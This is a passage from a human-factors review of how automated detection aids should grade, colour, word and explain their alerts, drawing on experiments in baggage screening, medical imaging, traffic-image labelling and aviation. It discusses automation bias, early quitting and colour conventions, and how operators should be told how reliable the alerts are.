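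Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the same pattern with 127 participants. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult, the conditions in which people have the most to gain from it.

This failure also occurs with realistic images and seems to be stronger there. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people searching bags fell even further short of the ideal than people in abstract tasks. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than individuals combined their own with an aid's, so a general difficulty with combining two opinions does not fully explain the failure.

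If people respond too weakly to a plain "target" or "no target", adding levels is unlikely to help much, because they would have to choose three or four criteria instead of two and shift each one far enough. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports similarly poor results with ratings, likelihood ratios and words, so misunderstanding the scale does not seem to be the main obstacle.

Another possible reason is that people ignore the grades to avoid the effort of reading and remembering them, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest. In their third experiment, they added points for correct answers and found no clear improvement, but the students were paid the same whatever they scored. A fairer test would be to pay people for accuracy, or to put the grade where they could see it while looking at the image.

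The same cases may also be difficult for both the person and the aid. The ideal formula assumes that their errors are independent, but Meyer and Kuchar warn that in practice the two often rely on related information. If each has a d′ of 2, their combined d′ can reach 2.83 when their errors are independent, but at most 2.31 when their errors have a correlation of .5.

The effect could be especially strong for a middle level, which passes doubtful cases to the operator. This helps only if the operator can see something that the aid cannot. In Zhou's experiment, people also found the bags with "Warning" and "Possible safe" messages harder to search. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, a computer drew the aid's evidence at random, so the aid's errors were unrelated to how difficult an image looked. Such simulations give graded advice its best chance of helping, but the students still gained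 nothing from the grades.

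## Colouring marks that show where to look

The verdicts in the previous section applied to a whole image, so the person still had to find the target. Many aids instead mark a location within the image. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, used both kinds of cue in a luggage-screening task: a green border around the whole X-ray image and a green circle around a possible target. A circle like this affects where people look first, how long they search and what they overlook.

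Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, estimate the time saved with a simple model. People who inspect similar-looking objects one at a time find the target, on average, after checking half of them:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect and reject one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A mark that always points to the target reduces the search time to a + T. With 48 objects and 0.4 seconds for each, that saves about nine seconds per search.

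An aid that marks places also has more chances to be wrong, because it classifies many places in every image. If an aid marks 90% of breast cancers and puts one false mark on every second mammogram, then in 1,000 mammograms with 5 cancers it would place four or five true marks and about 500 false ones. Only about 1% of its marks would be correct.

### When the mark is wrong

Warden and colleagues tested three cues with 56 students, who wore an augmented-reality headset that adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of a real room. Each target was one of 48 small objects built from toy blocks. The students saw a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched for it unaided or with one of the cues. An arrow pointed to the target wherever the student turned. A small map showed the target's position from above. An icon kept the picture in view but did not show where the target was.

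For half of the students, the cue was wrong in 2 of every 12 searches. In those searches the target was missing, and the room contained a look-alike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a separate block meaning "not present".

These students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was correct and 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the icon, the figures were 80% and 43%. Warden and colleagues attribute much of this drop in accuracy to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without properly checking it against the underlying data.

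The arrow pointed students to a candidate, which they only had to compare with a picture they had seen some seconds earlier. Students with the icon had to search the room themselves, but they could compare each candidate with a picture that was still in view. Searching with the icon took about 15 seconds longer than with the arrow, and also took longer than searching with no cue.

The two cues were also wrong in different ways. A wrong arrow pointed students straight to the look-alike. The icon showed the correct picture, but the object was not in the room. Students with the icon had to find the look-alike themselves before they could mistake it for the target, so the gap between 13% and 43% does not come only from how carefully people checked.

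Students with a wrong map did almost exactly as badly as those with a wrong arrow, even though the map was a flat diagram fixed to the display. This counts against Warden and colleagues' suggestion that the arrow was especially compelling because it appeared to be part of the real scene. The harm seems to come from being given a location, however the display presents it. Students took longer to respond when a cue was wrong, though, so they did not follow the cues entirely blindly.

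Even with these errors, students gave slightly more right answers overall with the arrow. At the rates above, 12 searches with 10 correct cues would produce about 9.2 right answers with the arrow and 8.9 with the icon. If people responded the same way at other levels of reliability, the arrow would still lead to more right answers as long as it was correct more than 77% of the time. But the errors with the arrow are concentrated in searches where the aid has picked out the wrong object. If those errors are more than 1.5 times as bad as the others, the icon is the better choice at the reliability Warden and colleagues tested, provided there is time for the slower search. These figures are rough, because each student had only two wrong cues of each type.

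### Targets outside the mark

A mark can also cause attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate so much on one place or display that they miss important things elsewhere. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset improved their performance more than a hand-held display did when the cue was right, and worsened it more when the cue was wrong. With the headset arrow, the soldiers also detected fewer of the high-priority threats that the aid had not cued.

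Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, measured this loss with 163 participants, most of them recruited online. Each display contained 12 faint letters on a noisy background that resembled breast tissue. Participants had to decide whether there was a T or all the letters were Ls. A third of the displays contained a T.

One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without a T. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for the "reliable" group and 25% of the time for the "unreliable" group. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

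| | Reliable circles | Unreliable circles | No circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found when circled | 89% | 84% | – |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | 42% | 62% | 63% |
| All targets found | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| Time to say correctly that a display had no target | 3.3 s | 4.5 s | 4.4 s |

In the first two columns, the times are for displays with a circle. Reliable circles helped participants find more targets overall. For every 100 targets, they found about 20 more of the 75 that had a circle, but about 5 fewer of the 25 that did not. Participants gave false alarms on about 4% to 6% of displays without a target, with no reliable difference between the groups.

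The participants with reliable circles missed more unmarked targets because they stopped searching sooner, which Moher and colleagues call early quitting. In an eye-tracking experiment they describe, people with similar marks looked at less of the display. Early quitting appeared within the first 30 scored trials, when participants with reliable circles found only 48% of the targets outside the circle, compared with 65% for participants without circles.

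Stopping sooner was partly sensible. Of 300 displays with reliable circles, 25 had a target outside the circle and 100 had a circle but no target. A participant who had correctly rejected the circled letter therefore faced a 20% chance (25/125) that the display contained a target, down from 33% at the start. With unreliable circles the chance rose to 43% (75/175), so it made sense to keep looking. But when a miss has very serious consequences, even a 20% chance of a target justifies finishing the search.

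Every display with a T also had a circle somewhere, so the experiment shows what happens when a mark draws attention to the wrong place, but not when an aid puts no mark on an image that contains a target.

### Marks graded by likelihood

Grading the marks could reduce both problems if people check faint marks more critically and keep searching after they reject one. St. John, Manes and Osga add in *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* that graded labels can keep weak but real signals visible, whereas a binary system treats everything below its threshold as noise.

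Three laboratory experiments from 2017 compared graded marks with binary ones in a simulation of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places in medical images. Each display had six patches of coloured dots. The dots tended to be redder in a target patch and blue-green in the others. Participants picked the patch that looked most like a target and rated how sure they were on a six-point scale.

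In the first experiment, with 15 people, the binary aid put a grey ring around 90% of targets and 10% of the other patches. Half of the displays contained a target, and each display had five or six non-targets, so in 100 displays the binary aid would produce about 45 true rings and 55 false ones. The graded aid put a ring around every patch, and the ring's colour ranged from grey for an unlikely target to turquoise for a likely one.

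The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the response criterion changes. Like d′, this measure is meant to be independent of the criterion. Accuracy was significantly higher with graded rings than with binary ones (p = .017), and participants did not take significantly longer.

The second experiment, with 12 people, gave the graded aid a harder test by comparing it with binary aids set at two different thresholds. The liberal binary aid marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches, and the conservative one marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches. The graded aid did better than the liberal one (p < .03), but its advantage over the conservative one could have been due to chance (p = .10). When the base rate of targets was 10% rather than 50%, participants missed more targets and made fewer false alarms with every kind of mark,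 so grading did not prevent the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

In the third experiment, with another 15 people, a coloured asterisk replaced the ring. One version graded only the patches that a binary aid would have marked and left the rest white. People did better with this version than with binary marks (p = .036). Grading every patch raised the area under the curve by only about one more percentage point, which was not significant. A designer can therefore leave the least likely places unmarked and still get most of the benefit.

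Grading did better here than in most experiments with whole-image verdicts. One possible reason is that people can compare marks on several places. A person who sees six rings can start with the strongest without knowing what percentage each colour stands for, whereas a single graded verdict helps only if the person shifts their criterion by the right amount. The grade was also next to the patch while people were judging it, so they did not have to remember the grade.

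However, the experiments provide little evidence about attentional tunnelling, because a display of six patches is easy to search completely and the researchers did not separately score the targets that the binary aid left unmarked. As in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the simulated aid's errors were also independent of the person's, which favours grading.

### Colour that shows where the system is unsure

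Colour can also show people where the system may be wrong. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*. They asked 120 participants to adjust boxes that a computer model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in images of street traffic, so that each box fit as tightly as possible. Developers use such boxes as labels to train the vision systems of self-driving cars.

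Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw plain boxes. The other half saw a coloured border on every box, ranging from blue for low uncertainty about the box's position to red for high uncertainty. The colour did not show how likely the box was to contain an object. A model can assign a very high probability to the presence of a car while its estimate of where the car ends remains uncertain, for example because a tree hides part of it. The researchers told participants to pay particular attention to red boxes but to check all of them.

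Each box's score for fit was the area it shared with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect fit scores 100%.

| Boxes | Average fit | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 86.9% | – |
| Corrected without colour | 88.3% | 26.7 s |
| Corrected with colour | 89.0% | 24.8 s |

The gain of 0.7 percentage points is small in absolute terms, but participants with coloured boxes improved on the model by about 50% more than those with plain ones. The evidence for better fit (p = .03) is stronger than the evidence for faster work, which was significant only in a one-sided test. Most of the benefit came from medium and difficult images. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adjusted for the boxes' initial quality, the gain in fit remained significant for those images but not for the full set.

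Colour changed which boxes people edited. Participants who saw plain boxes were more likely to adjust those with high model confidence than those with low confidence, even though the low-confidence boxes needed more correction. Participants who saw coloured boxes edited red (low-confidence) ones more often than blue (high-confidence) ones, and they edited the highest-confidence boxes less often than the group without colour did.

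Leaving blue boxes alone saves time if the model's estimates are right, but is automation bias if they are wrong. There was no sign of harm in this experiment, as the fit on easy images, where most boxes were blue, was no worse with colour than without. However, the model's estimates had been adjusted to match its actual errors. A model that often assigned high confidence to inaccurate boxes could lead people to skip the boxes that most needed attention.

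The score also covered only objects that already had a box, so it did not measure whether people overlooked objects the model had missed. Such objects may be common in street scenes. When the researchers relabelled the 97 images in the experiment, they added 430 objects, almost all of them distant or partly hidden cars, to the 566 in the dataset's original labels.

### Two meanings, two search orders

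Whether a red mark means "a target is likely here" or "the system is unsure here" can change where people look first. The four-level aid from the Berlin chemical plant shows the difference if we treat its 100 containers as 100 places in a scene. A target is in 14 of the 16 red places, 9 of the 18 amber, 6 of the 34 yellow and 1 of the 32 green.

Someone can start with the places most likely to contain a target, checking red, amber, yellow and then green, or start where the aid is least sure, checking amber, yellow, red and then green. The aid is least sure about amber places because half of them contain a target.

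Suppose that the aid's own answer is "target" for red and amber and "no target" for yellow and green. It is then wrong about 18 places, and a person who checks a place can correct the error. The two orders give these results:

| Places checked | Targets found, likeliest first | Targets found, least sure first | Errors corrected, likeliest first | Errors corrected, least sure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
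| 18 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 34 | 23 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 68 | 29 | 29 | 17 | 17 |

Colouring marks by how likely they are to be targets is better when people must find targets quickly, such as a guard who has to keep weapons from getting through. When the aid's answers will be kept unless someone corrects them, as in the labelling task, it is better to colour marks by how uncertain the aid is. The choice matters most when people have time for only a few checks.

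When targets are rare, ranking the levels by their chance of a target often gives the same order as ranking them by uncertainty. At a base rate of 1%, the red places in this example contain a target only 14% of the time. Red is both the likeliest level and the most uncertain, because its chance of a target is closest to 50%. The orders can differ only if places marked at one or more levels contain a target more than half the time. That is common in labelling, where most boxes contain a real object, but unusual in security or cancer screening.

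An operator who is used to colours that show how likely a target is may misread a display whose colours show uncertainty, and leave the most certain targets until last because those have the least urgent colour. The display should therefore state what its colours mean. The next section covers this and the choice of colours.

### Choosing which marks to show

The strength of a mark should reflect how likely it is to be right. An arrow or a bright circle suits places where the aid is usually correct, or where a person can confirm the target at a glance. If look-alikes are common, the display should also show a reference picture of the target so that people don't have to rely on memory. Warden and colleagues tested the arrow and the reference picture separately, so how well they work together is still unknown.

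An unlikely mark is worth showing only if the burden of checking it is less than k × p, where k is the harm of a miss and p is the chance that the mark is right, with burden and harm both measured relative to a false alarm. If a look is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, a mark that is right 1% of the time is worth checking only when a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Marks below this point add clutter and take time that people could spend on unmarked places.

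Weak marks should look clearly weaker than strong ones. Participants with unreliable circles still checked the circled letter early, but then searched the rest of the display as thoroughly as people who saw no circles. People might treat faint marks the same way, although Moher and colleagues did not mix strong and faint circles in one display.

The most direct way to keep people from neglecting unmarked places is to have them search the image before the marks appear. Radiologists often use detection software this way. Searching first loses most of the time that marks save, so it suits tasks where a miss is serious and there is no rush. Another option is to show a mark only when the person selects a place and requests the system's result for it. This helps people decide about something they have already noticed, but it doesn't help them find a target they have overlooked.

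Instructions alone are a weaker safeguard. In a 2023 experiment described by Moher and colleagues, people told to ignore the marks made fewer errors when the marks were wrong, but the marks still influenced them. For labelling, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest regularly asking people to review some boxes that the model is sure about. The corrections would also show whether the model had become overconfident.

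Quick checks are easier to keep up than thorough ones. St. John and colleagues recommend keeping the most important information visible at all times, so that even a busy operator can check it briefly without opening anything. On a marked image, the marks should therefore not cover nearby objects or make the rest of the scene harder to see.

A designer can estimate whether marks help overall by comparing the gain on marked targets with the loss on unmarked ones. If m is the share of targets that the aid marks, marks increase the total number found when

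m × gain > (1 − m) × loss

With reliable circles, the gain was 26 percentage points (from 63% to 89%) and the loss was 21 points (from 63% to 42%). At those rates, the aid has to mark at least 45% of targets to be useful. The designer should make this calculation for each type of target as well as overall. An aid that marks most guns but never marks a new kind of explosive could increase the total number of threats found while making screeners a third less likely to find the explosive.

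## Choosing colours and words for the levels

Each alert level needs a form that operators can see or hear, such as a colour, a word, a number or a sound. The form adds no evidence, so if 88% of the containers given a red light are faulty, the message "88%" gives the operator as much information as the light. But colour can make an alert easier to notice, and operators have learned meanings for colours elsewhere, which may differ from what the designer intended.

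### How much the format matters

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, tested whether a better format helps people use graded advice. They reused their task of judging blue and orange dots, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid always named a colour. In the first two experiments it also gave the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third it gave that strength in words, alone or with a visual scale.

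The numerical formats all express the same quantity. For example, a raw value of 1.22, a ratio of 39:1 and a confidence of 97.5% would describe the same evidence if the aid worked as it did in the earlier experiments and both colours were equally common. People did about equally well with every format, and far worse than the ideal, even though the percentage looks much easier to understand.

The experiments also appear in Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, so the two works are not independent evidence. None of the formats used colour to grade the evidence. Similar averages do not rule out a small benefit, and Bartlett and McCarley conclude only that changing the format is unlikely to improve performance dramatically.

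Labels can change behaviour without making it more accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. An aid recommended one plan and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, a label described the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer. Overall, students with labels did no better than those without. Showing how the aid had reached its recommendation did improve accuracy, probably because students could check its reasoning.

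*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier research, in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. People may also take a weak level to mean that the aid is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment on aircraft icing in which many pilots always rejected low-confidence advice. If there are two options and the advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who always rejects it is right only 40% of the time.

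The best results for colour come from the marks described in the previous section. Rings ranging from grey to turquoise helped people find targets, and borders ranging from blue to red helped them to correct boxes. Neither experiment compared colour with another way of showing the grade, but both suggest that a graded display does not need traffic-light colours.

*Effects of colour-coded compartmentalised syringe trays on anaesthetic drug error detection* reports a much larger gain. People detected drug errors with a d′ of 2.28 using colour-coded trays and 1.50 using conventional ones. However, the colours identified categories of drug rather than levels of likelihood. The colour-coded trays also had compartments, so some of the gain may come from the layout.

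### What red, amber and green already mean

Many operators already work with a colour code. For airliner flight decks, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* sets alert colours by urgency. Red is for warnings, which require the crew to respond immediately. Amber or yellow is for cautions, which the crew must notice immediately but can respond to later. Advisories, which may need a later response, can be any colour except red or green. The rule took effect in January 2011 and remained unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations as of February 2026.

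FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance that accompanies the rule, explains that green usually means "normal", whereas an advisory means that something is not normal. The rule for large helicopters, *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* (1976), reserves green for "safe operation lights".

Medical alarms follow the international standard IEC 60601-1-8, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), which also defines alarm priorities by urgency. Manufacturers set the priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. The standard has been under periodic review since October 2025. The US guides NUREG-0700 and MIL-STD-1472 contain similar conventions for nuclear control rooms and military equipment.

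| Setting | Red | Amber or yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Respond now | Notice now, respond later | Normal, not an alert |
| Large helicopters | Hazard that may need immediate action | Action may be needed later | Safe operation |
| Medical alarms | High priority | Medium or low priority | Not an alarm colour |
| Nuclear control rooms | Danger | Caution | Safe or normal |
| Military equipment | Failure that needs action | Marginal condition, caution or recheck | Satisfactory, proceed |

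These codes mostly describe how urgent or serious a condition is, not how likely it is to exist. A pilot who sees an amber caution can assume that the problem is real and that the response can wait a little. In a graded alert, amber may mean that the alert is false half the time but that a real problem cannot wait. An operator who reads amber the way a pilot does could delay an urgent check. The military "recheck" comes closest to what a middle likelihood level should mean.

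The conventions rest more on consistency and professional judgment than on detection experiments. When regulators proposed the current flight-deck rules, Airbus objected to some of the changes. In comments published by the EU's aviation safety agency in *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011), Airbus argued that there was no evidence its own colours had caused the confusion the proposal described. The dispute shows how little data either side had, though the lack of evidence does not mean the colours were harmless.

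A designer still has good reason to follow a code that operators already use. The FAA warns that crews may become desensitised to red, amber and yellow if these colours have too many other uses. It accepts them on weather radar and terrain displays, but asks manufacturers to show an operational need for any such exception. A likelihood scale on a flight deck should therefore normally avoid red and amber.

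### An unlikely but catastrophic event

Suppose a baggage aid can detect both bombs and nail scissors. The figures below are invented. As before, k is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss, and the expected harm of ignoring an alert is k × p.

| Finding | Chance that it is real (p) | k | Expected cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of a bomb | 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
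| Faint signs of a bomb | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Clear signs of scissors | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Faint signs of scissors | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |

Acting on an alert causes at most one false alarm, so the screener should act on everything except faint signs of scissors. But if colour shows likelihood, clear signs of scissors are red and faint signs of a bomb are green or yellow. Someone who takes yellow to mean "less serious" will wrongly put the scissors ahead of the bomb.

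Colouring by expected loss makes both bomb alerts red, so the screener has no way to tell alerts for clear signs of a bomb, which are true half the time, from alerts for faint signs, which are true once in a thousand. If faint signs are ten times as common as clear ones, only about 5% of the red bomb alerts will be real.

Showing severity and likelihood separately avoids both problems. Colour can show severity, as it does in most existing codes, while a row of bars shows the strength of the evidence. A possible bomb with weak evidence would then have a red symbol with one of four bars filled. Using colour for likelihood instead, as in a yellow message that reads "Possible explosive", is riskier because people may react to the colour before they read the words.

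Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, also recommend showing both severity and confidence. They observed operators in trials of several drone-detection systems and found alerts most effective when both were visible. Simple confidence badges were easier to interpret than numbers hidden in a menu. These findings are observations and expert judgments, not measured differences in hits and false alarms.

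Designers can also replace both scales with an instruction, such as "Open the bag". *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, recommends turning confidence into suggested actions where possible. This saves the operator from combining likelihood and severity under time pressure. But it hides the evidence, so the operator cannot easily adjust when the consequences change or the image suggests something else.

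Doroftei and colleagues recommend keeping alerts with low severity or low certainty unobtrusive, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* advises against showing low-confidence results in most cases. Taken literally, the first rule would make the alert for the faint bomb easy to miss, and the second would hide it. An alert's prominence should depend on the expected harm from ignoring it, and a separate mark should show how likely the alert is to be real.

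### Green as "nothing found" or "safe"

A green light from an aid means only that the aid has found little or no evidence of a target, but people usually take green to mean "safe". In the Berlin plant, 1 of 32 green containers was faulty, and in Zhou's baggage example, 2 of 42 bags marked "Safe" held a forbidden item. The label "No target found" would have been accurate for all of these containers and bags.

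People do not always trust the lowest level. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants checked green lights more often when more of those lights were wrong, though much less so when they were busy. The students in Zhou's study inspected "Safe" images carefully when the aid was weak.

In these experiments, faults were common enough for people to learn that green could be wrong. At a base rate of 1%, fewer than one in a thousand green containers in the Berlin example would be faulty. An operator could go weeks without seeing an error and reasonably conclude that green means safe. That assumption may be acceptable for chemical containers but not for bombs, so the wording matters most where operators are least likely to learn from experience that green can be wrong.

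There is little evidence about the label itself. According to Swanson, the lowest level in the 2009 aircraft experiment by Clark and colleagues was the word "OK" in a green box. Graded alerts helped when the aid was prone to false alarms but not when it was prone to misses, in which case "OK" would more often have been wrong. Clark and colleagues varied the aid but not the label, so their experiment does not show whether a different word or colour would have helped.

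Patterson and Kunar varied the message shown with mammograms that their aid had not flagged, and the version with the fewest misses showed no message for these. This gives some reason to avoid reassuring messages, although the other version that left them out had more misses.

If the screen stays blank, the operator cannot tell whether the aid found nothing or stopped working. A grey message that reads "Checked: no target found" shows that the aid is working without implying that the case is safe. Green is reasonable if the aid misses so few targets that operators can treat the case as clear without looking further.

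### Words that stay in order

Common warning words do not have a fixed rank. "Warning" is the highest level on an airliner flight deck, but it was the second of four in Zhou's aid and the weaker of two in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment. In research on product labels, people have generally rated "danger" above "warning" and "caution", but distinguished the last two less reliably. Those ratings concern how hazardous something seems, so even a consistent order would not make the words a good scale of likelihood.

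Words such as "likely" describe the right quantity, the probability of a fault, but they can become false when the base rate changes. In the four-level Berlin example, "Fault likely" is a fair label for red at a base rate of 30% but misleading at 1%, where most red lights are false. "Strong signs of a fault" is accurate at both base rates because it describes the evidence and not the probability, though operators still need to know how often such alerts are true.

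The order of labels such as "strong signs", "moderate signs", "weak signs" and "no target found" is clear even to someone who has never seen the display, and the words do not imply that a weakly supported threat would be minor. Before adopting a set, a designer can show operators the labels in random order and ask them to rank the labels by how likely a target is. Labels that people often swap need new wording.

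### Colour vision and backup codes

Many people with inherited colour-vision deficiency confuse certain reds, greens and yellows. The deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent and is less common in most other populations. In a team of ten men who each have an 8% chance of being affected, the probability that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Pilots and some other workers are screened for it, but workers in many jobs are not.

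An operator who cannot tell the red light of the four-level Berlin aid from the green one would lose almost all the information from its two most informative levels. Together, these lights cover 48 containers, of which 15 are faulty. That is 31%, almost the same as the 30% base rate. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the lowest possible number of errors rises from 18 to 30 per 100 containers, as many as without an aid.

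A difference in brightness may help such an operator, but the designer should not depend on it. Every level needs a second code that works without colour. The FAA suggests shape, size and position for displays with only one colour, and mentions outlines, texture and flashing for head-up displays, which project information into the pilot's forward view. The same codes help people who confuse colours. The FAA also advises testing whether people can tell the colours apart under their working lighting.

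In tests reported by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2000, control-room operators strongly supported giving alarms fixed positions because important alarms were easy to find. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* describes how six two-person crews worked in a realistic plant simulator with alarms in fixed positions, a mixture of fixed alarms and message lists, or alarms built into the process displays. The crews' performance differed little between the three arrangements, which the NRC attributes to good designs, plenty of other information and the crews' ability to adapt. With only six crews, the test could also have missed moderate differences.

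### Spoken levels

Speech can convey a level without taking the operator's eyes off another task. In Wickens and Colcombe's two small cockpit experiments, the third level did more harm as a coloured border than as speech. Spoken levels therefore seem less disruptive when the other task is visual, though they did not improve detection either.

Sounds can also vary without words. Swanson describes a 2002 driving simulation by Gupta, Bisantz and Singh in which a warning of a skid or collision was either always equally loud or louder in more urgent situations. People drove better when the loudness varied, partly because the constant alarm made them react abruptly. Loudness in this study expressed urgency, as most colour codes do, so a loud sound may be a poor choice for a threat that is likely but not urgent.

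Spoken alerts take time and then disappear. In the Berlin plant, where about six containers arrived each minute, speaking every red, amber and yellow alert would mean about four messages a minute. The FAA recommends presenting one sound alert at a time and letting more urgent alerts interrupt when a delay would matter. For medical alarms, the clause quoted by Har-El always requires a visual signal, and adds sound or speech where the risk calls for it. It is sensible to show every level on the screen and speak only the alerts that need immediate attention, including those for unlikely but catastrophic events.

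### How well supported each choice is

Few of these choices have been compared directly in detection experiments, so a designer should treat them with different degrees of confidence:

| Recommendation | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Expect little gain in accuracy from changing the words or numbers | Detection and decision experiments |
| Consider spoken levels when the operator's other task is visual | Two small experiments with student pilots |
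| Keep red and amber for urgency where operators already use them that way | Regulation and convention |
| Show severity and likelihood separately | Expert judgment and observation in trials |
| Write "no target found" instead of "safe" | Reasoning from the aid's errors, with weak experimental support |
| Describe the strength of the evidence in words with an obvious order | Reasoning, to be checked with the intended operators |
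| Add words, shape or position to every colour | Limits of colour vision, design guidance and operators' preferences |

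## Telling operators how reliable the alerts are

An alert's colour or wording can guide operators only if they know roughly how often alerts at that level are right. Designers can tell them how often the aid is right overall, how often each level is right, or how often the aid detects targets and correctly clears non-targets. They can also show the aid's confidence in each case, or let operators practise with feedback until they learn how reliable the alerts are.

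### Which figure to give

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, use the example of an airport aid that catches 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, 10,000 bags produce these counts:

| Output | Bags with a threat | Bags without one |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 |

The aid classifies 95% of all bags correctly, but only 95 of its 590 alarms are true, or 16%. A security officer who hears "95% accurate" and expects 95% of alarms to be real will overestimate the chance of a threat about sixfold. The hit rate is the share of bags containing a threat that set off the alarm, whereas the officer needs the share of alarms that are real. To work that out, the officer must know the base rate and combine it with both error rates, which most people find very difficult.

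Du and colleagues tested how much the choice of figure matters. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid searched drone photos for people who might be threats. The aid gave a "Danger" alert or stayed silent. Students had to leave the tracking screen to check the photos. In each ten-second trial, they could earn up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for a correct decision about the threat.

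Each student used a weaker and a stronger aid for 50 trials each. The researchers gave each group one kind of figure and kept it on the screen throughout:

| Figure given | Weaker aid | Stronger aid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share of correct outputs | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive values: "Danger" / silence | 54% / 92% | 78% / 97% |
| Hit rate / correct-rejection rate | 87% / 69% | 93% / 89% |

In the results below, compliance means reporting a threat after an alert without looking at the photos, and reliance means neither reporting nor looking when the aid is silent. Each cell gives the weaker aid first:

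| Figure given | Compliance | Reliance | Total points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share correct | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Predictive values led to significantly more reliance than either of the other figures. Students who knew that the system was nearly always right when it gave no alert could stay on the tracking screen. Students given hit and correct-rejection rates tracked worst and had the lowest total scores. The figure given had no significant effect on compliance, detection accuracy or rated trust.

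A misreading could explain the low reliance. With the weaker aid, a student who took the 69% correct-rejection rate to mean that 69% of silent trials were safe would expect a threat in 31% of them, when only 8% contained one. Du and colleagues had taught the students how to calculate their figure, so knowing the definition may not be enough to prevent this mistake.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. This is probability matching, in which students should rely on silence 92% of the time if it is right 92% of the time. But students could not tell which silent trials contained a threat, and checking one gained at most 0.4 points on average (an 8% chance of 5 points). In Schuler's very similar task, each check lost about four points of tracking. If checks lost nearly as many points in Du's task, the best policy was never to check a silent trial, and even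 84% reliance was too low.

Participants given the overall figure had about the same total scores as those given the predictive values, but the overall figure would be a poor choice where targets are rare. In the airport example it is 95%, although only 16% of alarms are true. The experiment does not show how much a figure adds to experience, because every group was given one and everyone received feedback after each trial.

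An overall figure also doesn't help people decide when to give up their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time. If the system did as well on these questions as on earlier ones, they could have gained about 26 percentage points by copying it. They switched less often when they were more confident in their first answer.

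### Confidence that changes with each case

An aid can show its confidence in the current case instead of its overall reliability. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that gave advice about icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

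These good results contrast with the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which confidence labels brought no overall benefit. The difference may lie in what low confidence meant. In the icing experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Tatasciore and colleagues used 90% and 60%. Suppose that there are two options, equally many cases at each level, and no other evidence:

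| Right at high / low confidence | Follow all advice | Reverse low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| 89% / 25% | 57% correct | 82% correct |
| 90% / 60% | 75% correct | 65% correct |

Operators can correct many decisions from a low-confidence label alone if it means the system is probably wrong. But if the system is still right 60% of the time when it shows that label, the label is useful only if it prompts operators to look for errors and they can find them.

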